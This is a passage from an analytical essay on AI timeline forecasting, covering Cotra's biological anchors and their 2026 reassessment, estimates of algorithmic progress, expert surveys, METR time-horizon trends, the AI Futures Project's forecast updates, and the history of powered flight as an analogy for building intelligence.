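The 20-watt comparison shows that a biological total cannot be used as it stands, which Cotra accepted, but not that the total is useless. She relied on a brief survey by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. The artificial versions typically used 10 to 1,000 times more energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make. If that pattern extends to computation, biological figures constrain what engineers will need, though only to within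 several powers of ten. But Christiano's examples came from other kinds of machine, so Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that thinking might not follow the pattern.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy at the time, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends it as a way to set rough limits on when TAI will arrive. Training one gigantic model is a brute-force route to TAI. If a cheaper route exists, developers will probably get there sooner, so the year in which they can afford brute force is a loose upper limit on the date.

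The raw lifetime figure of 10²⁴ and evolution's 10⁴¹ are about 56 doublings apart, or 40 years at 1.4 doublings a year. A range this wide is informative for someone who has never considered whether TAI could arrive this century, but it is little help to someone choosing between 2035 and 2055. People who treated 2052 as the likely date were using the method to pick a date within the range, which is what it does worst. An upper limit also doesn't show that TAI is far away.

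### The forecast after six years

The blogger Scott Alexander first reviewed this dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022), subtitled "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work". He returned to it in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of the forecast with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Crox also assessed Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, in which AI speeds up its own development.

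Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on hardware prices, which was impressive given that the most expensive published training run in 2020 had cost about $1 million. But they had expected better methods to make each operation about 30% more productive every year, and the real figure was 200%, a threefold gain. They forecast that effective computing power, which combines hardware and methods, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the error about methods accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall. Most of the rest came from small errors in the same direction, such as leaving out the trend towards longer training runs.

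Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained successive image-recognition networks until each matched AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times fewer operations, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI because researchers could not measure their progress towards it directly, as they could with a fixed image test. Alexander thinks she should have assumed faster progress, because matching AlexNet was an easy target by then and methods improve faster on hard problems, where researchers have more left to discover.

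The table shows how much the forecast for the medium-horizon anchor depends on how fast better methods reduce the computing requirement from 2020 onwards. It changes only that rate and keeps Cotra's figures for spending and prices.

| Operations needed fall by | Anchor affordable in about |
|---|---|
| Half every two years, as Cotra assumed | 2042 |
| Half every 16 months, as with AlexNet | 2039 |
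| Two thirds every year (a threefold gain) | 2032 |
| Five sixths every year (a sixfold gain) | 2029 |

Correcting one input to the measured threefold rate brings the forecast date forward by ten years. Crox found a similar shift, from 2043 to 2030, when he put all of Epoch AI's rates into Davidson's model.

These calculations leave out a second assumption that matters just as much. Cotra put a ceiling on how far methods could improve, which for the medium-horizon anchor was a factor of about 1,000 over the whole century. A threefold yearly gain reaches that ceiling in a little over six years. With the ceiling in place, the corrected rate gives 2043, no earlier than the original rate, because both reach the ceiling before the anchor becomes affordable, and after that only money and hardware can close the gap. The corrected rate therefore brings the date forward only if the ceiling is raised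 too. Raising it seems justified, since at the measured rate developers would have passed it during 2026.

Alexander concludes that the model's structure was sound but one bad estimate threw off its main forecast, and he points out that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had overturned the trends. A commenter on the forum LessWrong disagreed, arguing that the shift since 2024 is the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Developers have since made models more capable by letting them compute for longer before they answer, and GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier version had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Another reader answered that longer thinking had produced perhaps two years of progress at low cost, but that it soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs for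 long.

The reply's main complaint was about averaging. A rough estimate can still be useful despite several small mistakes. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, their product is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But an input that has nothing to do with the answer makes the estimate useless. The reply argued that the computation of nematodes is such an input, and that including it should have made readers distrust whatever process produced the other anchors. Alexander's defence is that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same forecast. He is right about the arithmetic, but this means the extra anchors barely changed the forecast.

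Yudkowsky's criticism holds up better than Alexander allows, though not for the reason Yudkowsky emphasised. The input that failed was the rate at which people learn to build AI, which doesn't depend on biology. Yudkowsky had put it second on his list of three and said it was much harder to quantify than hardware. His claim that biological totals are irrelevant remains untested, because nobody can compare the anchors with the compute a transformative model actually requires until someone has trained one.

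### Measured progress compared with the anchors

Even the corrected rate is uncertain. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, so Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from models that had taken overlapping sets of tests to place every model's ability and every test's difficulty on one scale. They then tracked how much computation it took to reach a given ability in different years, and estimated that methods were becoming about six times more efficient each year.

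Other estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to 60-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the standard figure as threefold, based on data from 2012 to 2023. That figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. MIRI compared the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level of ability with the least computation so far, and found gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

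Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure describes how cheaply developers can reproduce an ability that a model already has, partly by training on a stronger model's output. Cotra needed to know how quickly developers reduce the cost of an ability that no model has yet, and that cost may fall more slowly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly warns that three estimates seem to agree, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, but two are for the cost of training and the third is for the cost of running a finished model. The word "algorithmic" is also a little misleading because, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, the figure includes gains from better training data.

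The choice of rate also affects how much of the improvement is attributed to methods. In the figures Alexander uses, the computing power behind the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year while methods improved threefold, so the two contributed almost equally, although he attributes the improvement since 2020 mainly to giant data centres. If the sixfold estimate from Ho and colleagues is right, methods contributed more than computing power.

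Either rate can be used to compare a present-day training run with the anchors. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 with 10²⁶ operations, about a quarter of what Cotra expected $1 billion to buy in 2025. Cotra stated the anchors in terms of 2020 methods, so a fair comparison has to account for six years of improvement. Without that correction, the run falls short of every adjusted anchor. With a threefold yearly gain, 10²⁶ operations are equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ in 2020 terms, and with a sixfold gain, to about 5 × 10³⁰. Both figures fall between the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ and the short-horizon anchor's 10³¹.

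If developers have already trained models of this size, that is some evidence against the lifetime anchor, under which such models had a better than even chance of being transformative. World economic growth is far below 30%, although businesses would need time to put even a transformative model to use. The short-horizon anchor could still be right, because it predicts success only at around 10³¹ FLOP, which a model of this size does not reach. Alexander considers it ruled out because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have not become AGI, but the anchor concerns how long each training example must be.

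By the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra's favourite, the same model would be out of reach by a factor of between 6,000 and 400,000. But by early 2026, on Alexander's reading of the data, models were already completing tasks that take people hours, and were close to managing a full day's work. They learned to do this when no developer had the compute that Cotra's formula requires to train a brain-sized network on nine-hour examples. A transformative model may have to do much more, but the result favours her suggestion that skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, and therefore the lower end of her range of compute estimates.

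## Surveys and trend models in 2026

Forecasters can also estimate, without measuring the brain, when machines will match people. Some ask experts for dates, and others measure what AI systems can do and extend the trend. By late 2026, a large panel of experts expected AGI around 2050, while a well-known group of trend forecasters expected AI to take over AI research in 2027.

### What AI researchers expected

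All respondents to the October 2023 survey had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals, and Sandkühler and colleagues randomly assigned them different versions of the questions. The 1,714 who gave dates for HLMI were told to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what employers would adopt. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey of 738 researchers a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

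The question about full automation of labour, which 774 people answered, had almost the same wording as the HLMI question. Sandkühler and colleagues do not know why its 50% date, 2116, was about 70 years later, but they point to two differences in how they asked. They told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They also asked the occupations group to first estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then to name an occupation that would be among the last. People who have just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate may well give a later date for the whole economy.

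The forecasts also depended on the form in which respondents gave them. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second, so the overall estimate of 2047 combines dates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

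Analysts then turn these answers into a single forecast by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and combining the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement. The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. The usual fixed dates stop in 2073, so for respondents who were asked about fixed dates, a forecast like 2116 depends on how the curve continues after their last answer.

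AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a newer survey conducted in December 2024 and published in 2026, sums up the researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even these researchers were far too cautious about mathematics. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

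### The expert panel of spring 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same article instead sets the threshold at beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder in one respect because the 90th percentile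 is well below the top.

The organisers asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. If this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 figure assumes that the panel will agree this century, which has an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is half of that, or 40% rather than 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, midway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, at about 2057. These estimates are approximate because they combine medians from two separate answers. The forecast is also of when experts will agree, which could be years after the system itself appears, as the dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests.

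### How a trend becomes a date

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, produces the measurements that many trend forecasters use. Its *time horizon* is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, of which there are more than a hundred, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives an AI six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

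chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and the AI usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the AI's chance of success varies from one task to another. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

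METR found that an exponential curve fits the growth in time horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line does. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, then

arrival date = today + doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

In May 2026 METR measured an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If AI could replace software engineers once its 80% horizon reached a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon would have to become 645 times longer, which is 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take a little over three years. The table shows how the date changes with the target and the doubling time.

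| Doubling time | Eight hours | One working year | Three working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | October 2026 | June 2029 | End of 2029 |
| 5.5 months | December 2026 | August 2030 | May 2031 |
| 18 months | May 2028 | May 2040 | September 2042 |

Tripling the target from one year to three delays the date in the first row by only about six months. The doubling time matters far more, and forecasters disagree about it. The LEAP experts gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when their survey opened, so their forecast implies a doubling time of at least 18 months. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028. Both groups forecast a horizon of about three and a half hours for the end of 2026, and the Mythos measurement came close to that before the survey closed.

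A single model can distort these calculations. In October, Todd thought a six-hour horizon by the end of 2026 was on track. Reaching it from the 20 April figure of 1.5 hours would take two doublings in eight months, or one every four months, but reaching it from the Mythos result less than three weeks later would take one doubling in almost eight months.

### From "AI 2027" to the November update

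The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became known for "AI 2027", a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates all coding early in 2027, speeds up AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the group's own assessment, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would move the same events to between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August 2026, with more data, the group put the pace at 70–90%.

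Their own forecasts moved more than this. They tracked the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both men had shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. His median was about a year earlier than the table's steady doubling gives, presumably because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking.

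By the summer the group wanted a method that relied less on time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they turned to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

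months remaining = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, and set the target at 20. Uplift would then reach the target in 21 months, in May 2028. But the present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic employees reported an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because the programmers who valued AI most were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030. The group combined this method with two others, based on time horizons and company revenue. In August, their median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

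In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, this time for a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human team working without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. Now every author thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

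They supported the new date with several calculations. Extending the recent rate of progress gave July or September 2027, extending employees' reports of uplift gave mid-2028, and their full model gave February 2027 after they restricted it to match a new estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods rely on data from one company, Anthropic, and the same outside assessment of that company influenced their views more than anything else.

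### The assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined over 11 weeks whether AI was speeding up the company's AI research and development. METR's staff studied internal test results, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR takes donations and accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

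METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an index that puts results from many tests on one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

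The AI Futures Project converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. In August, the project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power for experiments. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up this year.

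The published figure depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

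Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, so readers know that its case rests on more than the index. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

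In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This judgement deserves considerable weight because METR saw the data and has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate. However, it covers only one company, and most of the argument for it is secret.

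### How the forecasters have done

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic, but what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

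Todd has a personal stake in this result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. He joined the LEAP panel that August, so he was also assessing his own forecasts. He does report his failures. He had predicted AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem or something similar by the end of 2027.

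Forecasters were wrong about revenue as well as benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even "AI 2027" predicted that the leading company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

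Experts have not always underestimated the pace of progress. Sandkühler and colleagues compared 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 survey and later ones, and found that the expected dates for 15 had moved later. The recent record is a good reason to distrust the LEAP experts' forecast of an 18-month doubling time. It is a much weaker reason to distrust forecasts for 2050, since a forecaster can underestimate test scores for a year or two and still be right that the last few abilities will take decades.

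### Why the dates are more than 20 years apart

| Forecast | When made | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandkühler and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Sandkühler and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
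| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI automates all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Definitions explain some of the gap, since an AI could outperform every AI researcher and still be worse than lawyers or architects at their own work. But the AI Futures Project also forecast AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which requires at least as much ability as the LEAP standard, and its date was still about 20 years earlier. Thresholds also seem to influence forecasts less than they should. HLMI in the 2023 survey includes physical work and every task, so it should come later than the panel's AGI, but its date is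 three years earlier.

A forecast's age can matter a great deal. The surveyed forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The LEAP experts answered before that autumn's results in mathematics and before METR's assessment. Their views had also changed slowly, with their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rising by only 0.2 on a ten-level scale over the previous nine months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found early in the year that the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power were already in the 2030s.

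Forecasters also differ in how much they trust the recent trend. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow because he expected progress to fall between the long-run trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster one continued. The LEAP experts seem to have allowed for a much sharper slowdown.

The largest disagreement is probably about feedback, meaning AI that speeds up the research that produces better AI. Two people who agree about every measurement so far could still choose dates decades apart because they disagree about feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on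 month-long projects. The 2023 survey asked about feedback only after HLMI, and the median respondent gave roughly even odds that feedback would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The AI Futures Project expects feedback to begin well before HLMI and to bring it forward.

### The case for slower progress

Sceptics of a 2027 date can accept every measurement above and still dispute what forecasters infer from them. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Most jobs involve other people, unstated background knowledge and results that no program can score. AI does worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. METR also estimates how long tasks take someone new to a project, not an experienced employee. Its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, so extrapolating to a working year goes far beyond anything METR has tested.

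The *International AI Safety Report* points out that AI researchers also work towards vague goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a new method helps. If AI writes code twenty times faster but each experiment still takes a month, the experiments limit the speed of research. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expect growth in training compute and in human research staff to slow down, so AI would have to make up for that slowdown before it could speed up progress.

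Evidence from ordinary work suggests steadier progress than the scenarios do. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to over 70% in the summer of 2025. The improvement was broad, with little sign of sudden jumps. If the trend continues, AI will complete most such tasks with 88–97% success by 2030, but only at barely sufficient quality. That is some way from replacing people, since at those rates a project with ten steps that must all succeed would work between 28% and 74% of the time, if failures were independent and nobody corrected them.

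Some forecasters who now expect rapid progress recently thought much slower progress was possible. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. He now expects a harder milestone in 2027, mainly because of an assessment whose best evidence is not public.

These objections weaken the case for 2027 more than they strengthen the case for 2050. The 2027 date requires the acceleration at Anthropic to be real, to continue, and to extend from well-specified tasks to all of AI research. For 2050 to be right, progress would have to become much slower than any recently measured rate, including the gradual improvement that Mertens and colleagues found, or machines would still have to lack a few abilities two decades after they can do most text-based office work.

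## Powered flight and the argument for principles over details

The surveys and trend models leave open how closely a machine has to resemble a brain. Many AI researchers think a loose resemblance is enough, and they often cite aircraft as evidence, since aircraft fly without feathers or flapping wings. The history of flight only partly supports them, because the inventors of the aeroplane learned a good deal from birds.

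### How inventors separated lift from thrust

Most early designs for flying machines were ornithopters, which flap their wings. A flapping wing has to hold the machine up and drive it forward at the same time, and birds do this with very complex movements. The engineer John Lienhard argues in the University of Houston's *The Airplane as a Bird* that copying birds delayed human flight for a long time.

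The English engineer George Cayley gave the two jobs to different parts. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission credits him with realising that the wings should provide lift while a separate source of power provides thrust. Cayley, in *On Aerial Navigation* (1809), began with large birds that hold their wings still and skim along a level path. Air pushes a slightly tilted wing up and also back, so an engine only has to overcome the backward push:

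thrust = weight × tan(angle of the wing)

In Cayley's example, a man and machine together weigh 200 pounds and the wing is tilted six degrees, so the thrust needed is 21 pounds. He took the speed, about 35 feet per second, from the flight of rooks.

The accepted theory of air resistance made this look hopeless. It implied that the force on a wing at six degrees would be about 1% of the force on a wing that met the air face-on, but French experiments had found 40%. Cayley dismissed the theory as useless for small angles and cited the flight of birds as further evidence against it. Birds helped him a great deal, although he did not copy their flapping.

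Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, took the measurements much further. He spun flat and curved wings on a whirling arm and recorded the forces on them. In *Bird Flight as a Basis of Aviation* (published in German in 1889 and in English in 1911), he reported that a curved wing gave more lift than a flat one at the same angle and speed. He also found that in a shallow descent, the air held a flat wing back but pushed a curved one forward. Massinari (2025) compared his apparatus with modern methods and found that it captured the trends reliably, although the sizes of the forces differed.

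Lilienthal then built gliders. Lukasch reports in *The aerodynamics of Lilienthal* that Lilienthal covered 80 feet in 1891 and 800 feet in 1893, before dying in a crash in 1896. He never accepted that engineers could copy only part of the bird. "We must take the bird for our model", he wrote, and he thought it useless to seek the same result by other means. His translator, A. W. Isenthal, believed Lilienthal had expected to achieve powered flight with partly beating wings.

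### What the Wright brothers took from birds

Wilbur Wright thought Lilienthal's method of balancing, by shifting his weight, was too weak. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), he wrote that he had watched buzzards recover from gusts by twisting their wing tips in opposite directions, which makes the bird roll like a windmill. He planned a glider with two wings, one above the other, that the pilot could twist in the same way, a technique later called wing warping.

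The brothers' 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had expected, according to NASA. Their prediction came from a formula of this kind:

lift = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*

Here *S* is the area of the wing, *V* is its speed, and *C* depends on its shape and angle. The Wright brothers took *C* from Lilienthal's tables. The Smeaton coefficient, *k*, gives the pressure of moving air on a flat plate. The accepted value was 0.005, but the brothers' flights suggested 0.0033, which NASA notes is very close to the modern figure. Cayley's experiments of 1809 imply about 0.0039, so a better value had been in print for ninety years.

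Correcting *k* lowers the predicted lift by a third, but the glider had produced only half the corrected figure. The brothers therefore built a wind tunnel to measure *C* themselves. They tested more than 200 surfaces in about two months, according to the National Park Service handbook on NPS History. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports that their formal tests covered 38 model wings at 45 angles each, and that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct. Those tables were for the wing shape he had used, so the rest of the shortfall presumably came from applying them to a different shape.

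The 1902 glider had better wings and a movable rudder. *The Secret of Flight* (Warren, 2023) reports that the brothers flew it more than 1,000 times that autumn. They added a 12-horsepower engine and made the first powered flights on 17 December 1903.

| Feature of birds | What aircraft designers did |
|---|---|
| Gliding on still wings | Kept it as the source of lift |
| Curved wings | Kept them, with measured curves |
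| Twisting the wing tips to balance | Kept it, using wires |
| Flapping | Replaced it with an engine and propellers |
| Feathers | Replaced them with cloth on a wooden frame |
| No upright tail | Copied this at first, then added a tail |

Copying biology can do harm. Lienhard explains that early designers left out the vertical tail because birds do not have one, but birds make constant small corrections that no early pilot could match. The 1901 glider, which had no rudder, would start to turn and then slip sideways.

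### The argument applied to intelligence

AI researchers who cite this history are making an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. More than one mechanism can perform the same function.
2. Evolution worked under constraints that engineers do not share.
3. Anyone who copies a whole organism also copies features that do not matter to the function.
4. Engineers should therefore find the principle behind the function and build it by the easiest means.

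In Marr's terms, the advice is to copy the computation and perhaps the algorithm, and to choose a new implementation.

Lilienthal in effect denied the first premise for flight, and aircraft proved him wrong. In support of the second, *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI, says that neurons are so much slower than transistors partly because a neuron also has to be a living cell that feeds on nutrients from the blood. Scienceline's *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves* (2017) adds that a brain, unlike a machine, has to assemble itself in the womb and repair itself throughout life.

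The usual example for the third premise is Clément Ader, a French engineer who modelled his steam-powered aircraft on a bat. It left the ground in 1890, but he could not control it. The Wrights also copied nature, taking their method of control straight from buzzards. They differed from Ader mainly in testing what they copied. The physicist Max Tegmark drew too sharp a contrast when he told Scienceline that Ader was obsessed with mimicking nature while the Wrights studied flight scientifically.

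Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, warned in *L'apprentissage Profond* (2016), his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, that "blindly copying biology without understanding the underlying principles is doomed to failure". In 2017 he put it more mildly: "You can get inspiration from biology, but you don't want to just copy it."

Ford (2019) uses the analogy to criticize AI's goals, arguing that the Turing test misdirected AI much as feathers and flapping misdirected early flight. A machine with an entirely unbiological design could still have this problem if its designers judged it by how human it seemed.

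### Kokotajlo's forecast from engines and muscles

Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the forecasters behind "AI 2027", used flight to argue about when transformative AI will arrive in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He was replying to people who expect it to take a long time because the brain is complex, efficient and poorly understood.

He asks them to suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a brain would be enough. Evolution would still have produced the brain people have now. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth even harder, and a childhood ten times longer would give a child many more chances to die. Evolution also tests millions of individuals in any case, so it gets intricate improvements almost free. The effect on a forecast can be written as odds:

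new odds that AI is hard = old odds × P(complex brain if AI is hard) ÷ P(complex brain if AI is easy)

If both probabilities are close to 1, learning that the brain is complex barely changes the odds. Before 1903, birds were just as puzzling. People could not explain how buzzards soared without flapping, and engineers still lack a complete theory of flapping flight.

Kokotajlo concludes that sceptics who point to a special property of the brain have to show both that transformative AI needs it and that engineers will not find it soon after they have enough computing power. His best candidate, adapted from Cotra, is learning from few examples, because a system that runs a company or leads an army cannot practise millions of times. He finds this a good argument but is not convinced, because someone in 1895 could have said something similar about steering an aircraft.

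He and an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, also plotted the power-to-weight ratio of historical engines and found that aircraft appeared at about the time engines matched bird muscle. The corresponding point for AI would be a training run on the scale of Cotra's unadjusted lifetime anchor. He calls the precedent weak evidence that transformative AI would follow soon after such a run.

Cayley had picked the same variable in 1809, writing that flight needed only an engine with more power for its weight than animal muscle. He thought a steam engine could already manage it, and estimated that one horsepower would require about 163 pounds of engine, fuel and water. But by the figures in his own example, each horsepower could hold up only about 150 pounds, so the engine could not have lifted itself. Cayley expected shallower wing angles to reduce the power needed, but he was still wrong about how close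 a suitable engine was.

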